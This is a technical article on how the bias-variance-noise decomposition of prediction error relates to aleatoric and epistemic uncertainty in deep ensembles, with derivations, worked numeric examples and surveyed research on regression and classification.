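# Bias, variance and noise as measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in deep ensembles

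## Prediction error, its three parts, and what a deep ensemble is

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that share an architecture and a training set and differ only in their random seeds. The seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Users average the networks' predictions and also look at how much they disagree. Many engineers and researchers treat the disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. They treat the noise that the networks predict as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible.

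The bias-variance decomposition, an older account of prediction error from statistics, splits a model's expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. It partly overlaps with the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, and comparing the two shows how much of the correctable error can appear as disagreement among the ensemble's members.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about an outcome that remains even for someone who knows the outcome's true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions. The first is whether a coin will land heads or tails, which even the best possible model of the coin can only answer with probabilities.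 The second is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but could remove that uncertainty by checking a dictionary.

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) uses the example of a coin that may or may not be fair, which involves both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Any estimate of the chance of heads is based on a finite number of past flips, so the estimate is uncertain. More flips reduce this epistemic uncertainty but not the randomness of the next flip, which is aleatoric.

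The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is of little use to someone who must decide immediately with the information they have. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that it matters when a model can decline to answer or when its users can collect more data, because more data can reduce only the epistemic part. The exact boundary between the two is disputed.

### Splitting the squared error

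Regression is the task of predicting a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, from a list of inputs x. The usual assumption is that the recorded outcome, or label, obeys

y = f(x) + ε

where f(x) is the true mean of the label at x, and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Nobody observes f. The modeller has a training set D, which is a finite batch of inputs with their noisy labels, and a training procedure that also needs a seed s. The prediction ŷ at x therefore depends on two accidents, the draw of D and the draw of s. Other examples or another seed would have produced another number.

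Now hold x fixed and consider the expected squared error, E[(y − ŷ)²]. The average runs over three things: the noise in a fresh label at x, the training set, and the seed. First write y − ŷ as ε + (f − ŷ) and square it. The cross term 2ε(f − ŷ) averages to zero, because the noise in a fresh label has mean zero and is independent of the data and the seed behind ŷ. This leaves

E[(y − ŷ)²] = σ² + E[(f − ŷ)²]

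Next, let m be the prediction at x averaged over all training sets of the given size and over all seeds. Write f − ŷ as (f − m) + (m − ŷ) and square again. Here f − m is a fixed number and m − ŷ averages to zero by the definition of m, so the cross term vanishes a second time:

E[(y − ŷ)²] = σ² + (f − m)² + E[(ŷ − m)²]

The three terms are noise, squared bias and variance. Noise is the variance of the label around its true mean at x, and it does not depend on the model. Bias is the difference between that true mean and m, the average prediction over training sets and seeds. Averaging over more training sets and seeds would not remove it. Variance measures how widely individual predictions spread around m. Squared bias and variance together make up the reducible error, which a perfect predictor would avoid.

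Authors differ on what the last average covers. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) follow tradition and derive the identity with an average over training sets alone. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) also average over random seeds. Averaging over both is better for neural networks because two training runs on the same data can give different predictions.

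Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, traces the supposed tradeoff between bias and variance to at least 1952, when the statistician Grenander described it as an "uncertainty principle". Neal credits a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues with bringing the bias-variance decomposition to machine learning.

### Variance from the data and variance from the seed

The variance term still mixes the two accidents. To separate them, fix a training set D and let only the seed vary. Write a(D) for the average prediction over seeds and v(D) for the variance over seeds. The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability, then gives

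E[(ŷ − m)²] = E[v(D)] + Var[a(D)]

where the average and the variance on the right both run over training sets. The first term is the seed variance: the scatter that random initialization and data order cause while the training set stays put. The second is the data variance: how far the seed-averaged prediction would move if the modeller had drawn a different training set. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, use the name "procedural variability" for the seed's contribution. A finer split is also possible. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) separates out an interaction term, for seed effects that change from one training set to another. The two-way split counts that interaction as seed variance.

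A modeller can redraw the seed as often as computing resources allow, but usually has only one training set. Neal, Mittal and colleagues made 50 new training sets by sampling from the original with replacement, and trained a network on each to estimate bias and total variance. To split the variance, they trained 100 networks for every network width, in a ten-by-ten design. They had no access to f and used the recorded labels in its place, so their estimate of bias includes any label noise.

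In experiments on CIFAR10 and SVHN, two standard sets of small images, seed variance fell as the networks grew wider, while data variance levelled off. In the widest networks, most of the variance came from the data. The networks had a single hidden layer and none of the usual regularization, so the proportions may well differ in the architectures people use today.

Those wide networks were overparameterized, meaning that they had enough parameters to fit every training label exactly. Neal, Mittal and colleagues generally kept training long after training accuracy reached 100 percent. In such a network, many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which setting training reaches. These settings can give different predictions on other inputs, which is one source of seed variance.

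The decomposition still holds for overparameterized networks, because its derivation doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Neal, Mittal and colleagues found that bias and variance both fell as network width increased. This contradicts the common belief, stated by Geman and colleagues and repeated in textbooks, that low bias comes with high variance.

### How a deep ensemble works

Combining neural networks is older than deep learning. Hansen and Salamon showed in 1990 that committees of neural networks outperform their individual members. Breiman later introduced bagging, which trains each model on a different random resample of the training data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used such committees to estimate uncertainty.

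1. Choose one architecture, and a loss function that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. In regression each network has two outputs, a mean and a variance, so it predicts the size of the noise as well as the label.
2. Make M copies of the network, five by default, and give each copy its own random starting weights.
3. Train every copy on the entire training set, with a separate random shuffle for each. The copies do not interact, so they can train in parallel.
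4. At a new input, run all M networks, the members of the ensemble, and average their predictions with equal weight. In classification this means averaging the probabilities that the members give to each class.

An optional extra was to train on slightly perturbed copies of the inputs as well.

The third step departs from bagging to improve accuracy. A resample drawn with replacement, of the same size as the original dataset, contains on average only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, so each network has less to learn from. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse, and that random initialization and shuffling were enough for good performance. However, because every member trains on the same dataset and is affected by the same chance features in it, the members' disagreement cannot show how the predictions would have changed with a different training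 set.

Averaging the members reduces error by lowering the seed variance. Huang and colleagues show that averaging M members divides the seed variance of a single network by M and leaves the data variance unchanged. The bias also stays the same, because the average has the same expected value m as each member's prediction.

Ten years on, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" for estimating uncertainty in deep learning. Five members is still a common choice, and the main drawback is still that an ensemble of M networks takes M times the computation of one. Gillis and Trappenberg also note that the advantage narrows once the individual members are calibrated (their stated probabilities match observed frequencies), and that some researchers have recovered much of the benefit with less computation.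 In a benchmark that Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran in *probly* on a large image-classification task, a deep ensemble clearly beat a single network at recognizing images unlike the training data, but the single network was highly competitive at picking out the predictions most likely to be wrong.

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (July 2026) is an engineering study that uses a deep ensemble in a typical way. Its networks stand in for slow physical simulations of a car's bumper beam in a crash. The ensemble has ten networks, with seeds 0 to 9, and the study reports uncertainty as a band of two standard deviations either side of their mean prediction. It treats the spread of the ten predictions as epistemic uncertainty, on the grounds that the spread reflects what the training data leave undetermined.

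### A worked example

A small example, worked by hand, shows how much of the reducible error such a spread contains. Suppose the true mean of the label at some input is 2, the noise variance is 1, and the modeller has ten independent labels for that input. The predictor takes their average, multiplies it by 0.8, and adds a random error that depends only on the seed, with mean zero and variance 0.05. The factor 0.8 represents regularization, which limits how much a model fits noise, often by shrinking its weights or outputs toward zero. The seed error represents the effect of random starting weights and shuffling. It is independent of the data, so there is no interaction term.

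Over all possible training sets, the average of the ten labels has mean 2, so the mean prediction is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the bias is 0.4. The average has variance 1/10, and multiplying the average by 0.8 multiplies its variance by 0.64, so the variance of the prediction is 0.064.

| Part of the error | Calculation | Value | Part of the spread over seeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | given | 1 | no |
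| Squared bias | (2 − 1.6)² | 0.16 | no |
| Data variance | 0.8² × 1/10 | 0.064 | no |
| Seed variance | given | 0.05 | yes |
| Expected squared error | sum | 1.274 | |

A deep ensemble here consists of many predictors that all use the same ten labels. If those labels average 2.3, the members scatter around 1.84 with variance 0.05. If the labels average 1.7, which is just as likely when the noise is symmetric, the members scatter around 1.36 with the same variance. The second ensemble is centred four times as far from the truth as the first, but a user who looked only at the spread could not distinguish them.

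The reducible error of a single predictor is 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.05 = 0.274, and the spread includes 0.05 of it, a little under a fifth. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) prove in general that as the number of members grows, the spread of a deep ensemble converges to the seed variance and includes none of the data variance. Averaging still reduces the error. With five members, the seed variance of the averaged prediction drops to 0.01 and the expected error to 1.234. With unlimited members, the error would be 1.224, which still includes all of the squared bias and data variance.

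These numbers were chosen to make the example easy to follow, so the one-fifth is not evidence of what is typical in real networks. The shrinkage is also heavier than a well-informed modeller would choose. A factor of 1 would remove the bias, raise the data variance to 0.1 and lower the single predictor's error to 1.15. More data would help less, because using 1,000 labels instead of ten would reduce the data variance to 0.00064 but leave the squared bias at 0.16 if the factor stayed at 0.8.

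## How noise, bias and variance map onto the two kinds of uncertainty

In the squared-error decomposition, noise is the aleatoric part, and squared bias and variance together are the epistemic part. This match holds by definition for Gruber and colleagues, who equate aleatoric uncertainty with the variance of the label at a given input and call everything else epistemic. Someone who knew the label's true distribution at x would predict its mean, f(x), and still have an expected squared error of σ². Jiménez and colleagues state the match for a wide family of losses, with generalized bias and variance as the epistemic terms.

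However, uncertainty is a different sort of thing from bias and variance. Uncertainty belongs to someone who has one trained model and does not know the truth, while bias and variance are averages over training sets and seeds that this person never sees. The mapping equates their amounts, in that squared bias plus variance is the average squared error due to not knowing the truth. In a single case, this error can be larger or smaller. In the earlier example of the shrunken average, the true mean is 2. If the labels in a training set happened to average 2.5, the ensemble would be centred on 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, which is exactly right, but its owner would have no way of knowing that.

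Squared error also scores only the predicted mean. A model that predicted f exactly but got σ² badly wrong would have no bias and no variance, yet its user would still not know how far labels stray from the mean. Gruber and colleagues include that ignorance in epistemic uncertainty. Log loss penalizes the error in σ² because it scores the whole predicted distribution.

### Noise in the training labels

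Noise affects the error through both the test label and the training labels. In the shrunken-average example, the data variance is 0.8² × σ²/10, which is 0.064 when σ² = 1 and would be 0.256 if σ² were 4. All of it comes from noise in the ten training labels. If those labels had no noise, the average would be the same every time and the data variance would be zero.

This effect of noise is nevertheless epistemic. It shrinks as training labels accumulate, while the noise in the fresh label stays the same. (In most problems the data variance has another source as well, namely which inputs the training set happens to contain. The example has only one input, which rules that out.)

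Gruber and colleagues point to the same double role in a textbook formula for linear regression. The interval that should contain a new label has a half-width proportional to

σ̂ √(1 + h)

where σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise, and h measures how poorly the training data pin down the fitted line at that input. The 1 is there for the new label's own noise, and h shrinks as data accumulate. For a plain average of ten labels, h is 1/10. They conclude that even in so simple a model the total uncertainty does not split into a sum of aleatoric and estimation parts. That is right about the half-width: √1.1 is about 1.05, whereas 1 + √0.1 is about 1.32. But the squares do add up, to 1 + 0.1, if σ is known. What the formula really establishes is that the two parts move together, because both are multiples of σ. Where labels are noisier, a model fitted to them is also less certain,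 and rightly so.

### "Irreducible" depends on the inputs

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for someone who can use only the inputs x. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a fair die. The roll is pure chance to someone with no inputs, but if the die's starting position and every rotation were measured, the roll would be predictable and no aleatoric uncertainty would remain. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, likewise treats aleatoric uncertainty as reducible in practice by measuring additional features, although doing so changes the problem.

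The law of total variance gives the size of the change. If z is an unmeasured feature, then

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, z)] + Var(E[y | x, z])

The left side is the noise for someone who sees only x. The first term on the right is the average noise for someone who also sees z. The second term is the variation explained by z, which looks like noise to someone who sees only x.

Suppose that in the running example z takes two equally likely values, and that the label's mean is 1.5 for one and 2.5 for the other. The difference between these means accounts for 0.25 of the noise, so measuring z lowers the noise from 1 to 0.75. But the model now has two means to learn, with perhaps five labels for each. If it shrinks each average by the same factor of 0.8, the data variance rises from 0.064 to 0.096, and the squared bias, averaged over the two cases, rises from 0.16 to 0.17. The total expected error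 falls from 1.274 to 1.066, but its reducible part grows from 0.274 to 0.316. Adding a feature thus removes some aleatoric uncertainty and converts some into epistemic uncertainty.

Gruber and colleagues prove that the noise is no higher than before for at least one value of z, but it can be higher for others. They give the case of labels from annotators of unequal reliability. Knowing who labelled an example may not help predict the label, but it still reveals that some labels are much noisier than average.

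Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, describe a case in which the two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate. A chatbot that is unsure of the right answer can ask the user a follow-up question. This lengthens the current string but doesn't change the space of possible inputs, which is all strings up to some length. One can call the uncertainty before the question aleatoric, because the conversation so far does not determine the answer, or epistemic, because the chatbot can find out more. If the definition is relative to the input, the uncertainty is aleatoric given the conversation so far, and asking the question moves the chatbot to another input. That is consistent, but it means the chatbot should not give up just because its uncertainty is aleatoric, since it can sensibly ask the question.

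### Approximation error and estimation bias

Bias has two sources, and more data affects them differently. *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) separates them using the best model in the class, the one with the lowest expected error under the true distribution. Approximation error is the gap between that model and the truth. A straight line has approximation error on a curved relationship, however many points it is fitted to. Estimation bias is the further gap in expected error between the best model and the average prediction over training runs.

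More data cannot reduce approximation error, because its definition does not involve a training set. Only a richer class of models can. Jiménez and colleagues expect it to vanish for many deep networks, which can approximate almost any function, and argue that estimation bias therefore deserves more attention. They trace estimation bias to finite training sets and regularization. Gruber and colleagues object to the common view that flexible networks make model error negligible, because that view assumes every relevant feature is present and measured without error. The two groups disagree partly about what to compare the model with. A missing feature counts as noise if the comparison is with the best possible prediction from the recorded inputs, but as a shortcoming of the model if it is with the best prediction from all relevant features.

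In the shrunken-average example, the predictor could output any number, including 2, so the approximation error is zero and the whole squared bias of 0.16 is estimation bias. Whether more data would remove it depends on how the modeller regularizes. If the factor is fixed at 0.8, the bias stays the same however many labels there are. Ridge regression, a standard method that adds a penalty on large coefficients to the squared error, instead multiplies a plain average by n/(n + λ), where n is the number of labels and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 2.5, the factor is 0.8 at ten labels but about 0.9975 at 1,000, where the squared bias is only about 0.000025. Estimation bias therefore shrinks with more data as long as the regularization grows more slowly than the number of labels.

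Estimation bias can also be negative. Brown and Ali show this with regression stumps, models that predict one number below a threshold and another above it. One stump jumps from 6.1 to 9 at x = 1.6, and another jumps from 7 to 9.8 at x = 2.1. Their average takes three values, 6.55, then 8, then 9.4, while a single stump can take only two. The average may therefore fit the truth better than the best stump does, in which case the negative estimation bias cancels some of the approximation error. In their experiment with regression trees on synthetic data, the bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six although the approximation error had not, so zero bias does not prove that the model class can express the truth.

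| Part of the error | Kind | Does more data of the same sort remove it? | What else reduces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | aleatoric | no | new input features, which change the problem |
| Approximation error | epistemic | no | a richer model class |
| Estimation bias | epistemic | yes, if regularization weakens relative to the data | less regularization |
| Data variance | epistemic | usually | more regularization |
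| Seed variance | epistemic | not necessarily | averaging over more seeds |

Jiménez and colleagues also count a shift in distribution between training and use as a source of epistemic uncertainty. The decomposition has no separate term for it. If some kinds of input were merely rare in training, the resulting uncertainty appears as bias and variance at those inputs. If the relationship between input and label has changed, f must stand for the new relationship, and the discrepancy becomes part of the bias.

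### The same split for log loss

Classifiers output a probability for each class, and modellers usually train them on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred. Write p for the true class probabilities at an input and p̂ for the predicted ones. The expected log loss is then

H(p) + KL(p‖p̂)

Here H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the true probabilities and corresponds to the noise. The second term, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ), is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones and positive otherwise, so it represents all of the epistemic uncertainty.

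To split it into bias and variance, average the logarithm of each predicted probability over training sets and seeds, undo the logarithm, and rescale so that the results sum to one:

p°ᵢ = exp(E[log p̂ᵢ]) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(E[log p̂ᵢ])

This p° is the normalized geometric mean of the predictions. By its definition, E[log p̂ᵢ] = log p°ᵢ + log Z. Substituting that into the expected divergence gives

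E[KL(p‖p̂)] = KL(p‖p°) − log Z

The equation holds for any p. Putting p° itself in place of p makes the first term on the right zero, so −log Z must equal E[KL(p°‖p̂)]. Hence

E[KL(p‖p̂)] = KL(p‖p°) + E[KL(p°‖p̂)]

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Heskes first published this result in 1998 and later derived it from a more general theorem in *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025).

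For example, suppose there are two classes and the true probability of the first is 0.6. Half of all seeds lead to a prediction of 0.9 for that class and the other half to 0.5, whatever the training set. The geometric means of the two classes' predicted probabilities are √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.671 and √(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.224, which rescale to p° = 0.75 for the first class. In natural logarithms, the bias is 0.054 and the variance is 0.112, which add up to the expected divergence of 0.166. The entropy of the true distribution adds another 0.673. If the centre were the ordinary average of the predictions, 0.7, the bias and variance terms would be 0.023 and 0.118. These add up to only 0.141, so the decomposition would fail.

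### Why the centre depends on the loss

The ordinary mean was the right centre for squared error because it made a cross term vanish. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, a note that first circulated in 2013, shows what replaces it for other losses. A Bregman divergence starts from a convex curve F and measures how far the curve at one point lies above its tangent at another:

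D(a‖b) = F(a) − F(b) − F′(b)(a − b)

With F(a) = a² this is the squared error. With F equal to negative entropy it is the KL divergence.

The centre of the predictions is the point z with the smallest expected divergence D(z‖p̂). Setting the derivative to zero gives F′(z) = E[F′(p̂)], so finding z means applying F′ to each prediction, averaging the results, and applying the inverse of F′. For squared error, F′ is multiplication by two, so the centre is the ordinary mean. For KL divergence, F′ is a logarithm plus a constant, so the centre is the geometric mean, rescaled because probabilities must sum to one. The centre of the labels is the second argument of the divergence instead of the first, and Pfau shows that it is the ordinary mean for every choice of F. The true probabilities p are therefore still the reference point under log loss.

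Heskes shows that swapping prediction and label inside the KL divergence makes the ordinary mean the centre of the predictions. Heskes also proves that the centre must be the minimizer in any decomposition whose variance does not depend on the labels and whose bias depends on the predictions only through their centre. Among continuous losses that are zero only when prediction and label coincide, only Bregman divergences allow such a decomposition, up to a change of variable.

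Absolute error and the misclassification rate therefore have no clean split into bias and variance. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can still be separated, because the reducible error is still the excess over the error of the best possible predictor. Brown and Ali describe an alternative that James proposed in 2003, which divides this excess into two effects. The first is how much worse the central prediction does than the best one, and the second is how much worse a typical model does than the central prediction.

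*Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) extends the result to every strictly proper score, meaning every scoring rule on which only the true distribution does best on average. For classifiers, the paper's variance term can be computed from the logits alone, which are the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities. With two classes, the logit is log(p̂/(1 − p̂)). In the example, the logits are about 2.197 and 0. Their average is 1.099, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75, the same geometric centre as before. The variance is the average of log(1 + e^logit) over the predictions, minus the same function of the average logit. This gives 1.498 − 1.386 = 0.112, which matches the earlier value.

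Averaging the members of a deep ensemble does not change the bias under squared error, but under log loss, averaging their probabilities moves the prediction away from the centre p°. In the example, a large ensemble would output 0.7 instead of 0.75. This is better if the truth is 0.6, where the divergence falls from 0.054 to 0.023, but worse if the truth is 0.8, where it rises from 0.007 to 0.026. *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (2022) gives an averaging rule that lowers the variance without changing the bias under any Bregman divergence. For log loss, the rule is to average the log-probabilities and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

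The same paper proves that estimating bias and variance with one source of randomness held fixed overestimates the bias and underestimates the variance. If the training set were fixed in the shrunken-average example, the data variance of 0.064 would be counted as bias. The estimated squared bias would then be 0.224 on average, and the estimated variance would be 0.05.

### The case against the two words

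Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use these two terms for too many different quantities. In one popular usage they survey, "aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the randomness of the process that generated the training data, the randomness of the test data, the average entropy of a model's predictions over its plausible parameter settings, or the entropy that would remain after training on infinite data. These quantities are equal only in special cases. For example, the first two can differ when a model is trained on one hospital's records and used at another hospital.

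Their replacement defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the action they believe is best. For squared error, this is the variance of their beliefs, and for log loss, it is the entropy. The reducible part is how much that expected loss would fall, on average, with unlimited further data, and the rest is irreducible. The split depends on the loss, the learning method and the policy for gathering data.

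This split differs from the one between noise and bias plus variance. Suppose someone fits only straight lines to a curved relationship and estimates the noise from the scatter around the line. Even with unlimited data, their remaining uncertainty would include the approximation error. That error is irreducible for them, although a colleague with a more flexible model could remove it. The subjective measure also assigns very little uncertainty to a model that is confidently wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and hold that a model's uncertainty is not a reliable guide to whether to trust the model, and that only external tests can provide one.

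Kirchhof and colleagues collect definitions of epistemic uncertainty that contradict each other. Suppose a learner has concluded that the probability of an event is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, and considers the two equally likely. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement among plausible models, it is at its maximum here. If it depends on how many models remain plausible, it is close to its minimum. Other researchers define it by the density of training data near the input, and they can't answer without knowing that density.

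If uncertainty is measured as expected squared error, the disagreement view is right. The learner's best guess is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1. If the learner had believed every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the expected squared error would have been only 0.083. But a single observation would remove all of the error here, compared with only a third of it in the other case. One of the rival definitions measures how wrong the learner may be now, and the other measures how much it still has to learn.

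Kirchhof and colleagues also cite Mucsányi and colleagues' comparison of twelve methods that output separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. For every method, the two estimates ranked inputs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on the two numbers separately, but it is a weaker argument against the concepts themselves. Some correlation is legitimate because noisy labels make fitted models more uncertain, and a poor estimator of a quantity does not show that the quantity is ill-defined.

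### The case for keeping them

The best defence of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is that it is exact once the inputs and the loss are fixed. At a given x, the label has one true distribution. The loss that remains even when that distribution is known is aleatoric, and any loss beyond that is epistemic. Unlike the split Bickford Smith and colleagues propose, this one does not depend on which model was trained, so it can reveal that a model is confidently wrong. Most of the contradictions Kirchhof and colleagues list come from leaving the inputs unstated, using the best model in some class as the standard instead of the truth, or confusing an estimate with the quantity it estimates. They would keep the two terms but want authors to define them each time.

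The distinction also helps in active learning, where a modeller picks the inputs most worth labelling. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments by Nguyen and colleagues in which choosing inputs with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing at random or by total entropy, while choosing inputs with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. Bickford Smith and colleagues find that mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement among a classifier's plausible models, also beats total entropy, even in settings where total entropy is the better estimate of how far the model's uncertainty would eventually fall. They suggest that mutual information tracks how informative the next label would be about the parameters, which matters more when labels arrive a few at a time. A score's success in active learning is therefore evidence that it is useful, but much weaker evidence that it measures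 the reducible error.

The critics' strongest objection is to calling epistemic uncertainty "reducible". More data reduces data variance and often estimation bias, but not approximation error, so high epistemic uncertainty does not always mean that more data will help. Seed variance is easier to reduce by training more networks on the existing data.

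## How an ensemble divides its uncertainty in two

The standard formulas split a deep ensemble's uncertainty using only its members' predictions, because the true values at each input are unknown. The formulas are arithmetically exact, but how well they estimate the real noise and the real reducible error depends on what the members have learned.

### The split for a predicted number

In regression, let μₘ be the mean that member m predicts and σ̂²ₘ its predicted noise variance. Imagine picking one of the M members at random and then drawing a label from the Gaussian distribution it predicts. By the law of total variance, the variance of that label is

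total variance = (1/M) Σ σ̂²ₘ + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the members' means. The first sum is the average predicted noise and the second is the variance of the members' means. Suppose five members forecast tomorrow's temperature as 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees, with predicted noise variances of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The average predicted noise is 4, the variance of the means is 2, and the total is 6. A user of the standard formula would call two thirds of the uncertainty aleatoric and one third epistemic.

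The 2 in this example is a very rough estimate. If the predictions of networks with different seeds follow a Gaussian distribution, a variance estimated from M of them has a relative standard error of √(2/(M − 1)). That is about 0.71 for five members and 0.47 for ten, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 201 members. With five members, the estimate falls between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true seed variance 95 percent of the time, so two inputs with the same seed variance can easily show very different spreads. The formula also divides by M, while an unbiased estimate would divide by M − 1, so the spread of five members is 20 percent too low on average. The average predicted noise is usually much steadier because it is a mean of five similar numbers.

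### The split for class probabilities

In classification, let pₘ be the class probabilities that member m predicts and p̄ their average. The usual measure of total uncertainty is the entropy of that average, and it splits as

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + mutual information

The average entropy of the members' predictions serves as the predicted noise, because if a member's probabilities were the true ones, their entropy would be the noise under log loss. The rest of the total entropy is called mutual information because it measures how much, on average, a label drawn from a randomly picked member's prediction would tell us about which member produced it. If all members predict the same probabilities, the mutual information is zero.

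A second version replaces entropy with the quadratic measure U(p) = 1 − Σ pᵢ², the expected squared distance between p and the label when the label follows p and is written as a 1 for the class that occurs and 0 for the others. Here the total U(p̄) equals the average U of the members plus the variance of their probabilities, summed over classes. (Some software divides that variance by the number of classes, which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.)

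Two small ensembles illustrate how the formulas separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In the first, one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other predicts (0.1, 0.9). In the second, both members predict (0.5, 0.5).

| | Members disagree | Members agree |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged prediction | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Entropy of the average, in bits | 1 | 1 |
| Average entropy | 0.47 | 1 |
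| Mutual information | 0.53 | 0 |
| U of the average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average U | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the probabilities | 0.32 | 0 |

Both ensembles give the same averaged prediction and the same total uncertainty. They can be told apart only by their members' individual predictions. In one ensemble, the two networks confidently predict different labels, while in the other, both networks assign each label a probability of one half.

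### Mutual information is not the log-loss variance

Mutual information can also be written as an average KL divergence. By definition, KL(pₘ‖p̄) is −H(pₘ) − Σ pₘᵢ log p̄ᵢ, where i runs over the classes. Averaging over members turns the last sum into −Σ p̄ᵢ log p̄ᵢ, which is H(p̄). Therefore

mutual information = (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ‖p̄)

This resembles the variance term of the log-loss decomposition, which was the average of KL(p°‖p̂), but the divergence runs in the opposite direction and uses the ordinary mean p̄ instead of the normalized geometric mean p°. For the two members that disagree, both means are (0.5, 0.5) by symmetry, so the direction alone explains why the result here is 0.53 bits while the variance term is 0.74 bits.

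The gap widens as the members become more confident. If they predict (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999), mutual information is 0.99 bits and the variance term is 3.98. Mutual information cannot exceed log₂ M bits, or 2.3 bits for five members, however many classes there are. The variance term has no upper limit, because log loss grows indefinitely as the probability a member gives to a class that occurs approaches zero.

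KL(pₘ‖p̄) is the extra log loss from predicting p̄ when pₘ is the truth. Mutual information is therefore the expected reducible loss of the averaged prediction if each member's prediction is equally likely to be the truth. The variance term is the extra loss from using a single member when the truth is the centre p°. Gillis and Trappenberg describe an alternative by Schweighofer and colleagues that averages the KL divergence over all pairs of members. This average equals mutual information plus the average of KL(p̄‖pₘ), which in the example is 0.53 + 0.74 = 1.27 bits. It is more sensitive to disagreement than mutual information, but a single near-zero probability can dominate it.

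These differences vanish under squared error, because squared distance is the same in both directions and its centre is the ordinary mean. The variance of the members' means in regression, and of their probabilities in the quadratic version for classifiers, estimates the variance term of the matching decomposition with the training set held fixed. That term is the variance across seeds, and the estimates are unbiased apart from a factor of (M − 1)/M.

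### How a network learns the noise

A regression network has no labels for the noise. It learns to predict the noise from the sizes of its own errors, through the Gaussian likelihood, a method that goes back to Nix and Weigend in 1994. For each training example the loss is, up to a constant,

½ log σ̂² + (y − μ)² / (2σ̂²)

A larger predicted variance σ̂² makes any given error cheaper but raises the logarithm. To find the best compromise, hold the prediction μ at some input fixed and average the loss over fresh labels there. Setting the derivative with respect to σ̂² to zero gives σ̂² = E[(y − μ)²]. That expected squared error has the two parts derived at the start, so the best predicted variance is

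σ̂² = σ² + (f − μ)²

The aleatoric estimate equals the true noise only if the predicted mean is exactly right. Any error in the mean counts as noise, so the estimate includes some epistemic uncertainty.

In the shrunken-average example, a modeller who fitted σ̂² to fresh labels would get 1.274 on average instead of the true noise of 1, because the "aleatoric" estimate would include all of the squared bias, data variance and seed variance. For the two ensembles with the same spread of 0.05 but very different errors, the average predicted noise would be 1.08 when the ten training labels average 2.3 and 1.46 when they average 1.7. The predicted noise therefore reflects the difference in error that the spread misses, but a user who follows the standard reading would conclude that the labels are noisier and that nothing can be done about it.

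The total variance is also too high. The average of (f − μₘ)² over members equals (f − μ̄)² plus the spread, and the formula for the total then adds the spread again. The expected squared error of the averaged prediction is only σ² + (f − μ̄)², so the total exceeds it by twice the spread. In the ensemble whose labels average 1.7, the total variance is 1.51 and the expected squared error is 1.41.

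In *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) derived the formula for σ̂² and measured the inflation. They trained five-member ensembles on 1,000 points from the curve x(1 + sin x), with Gaussian noise of known variance added to the labels, then fitted a single noise variance to the residuals.

| True noise variance | Estimate from the ensemble | Excess |
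|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| 1.0 | 2.60 | 1.60 |
| 2.0 | 4.72 | 2.72 |
| 8.0 | 10.54 | 2.54 |

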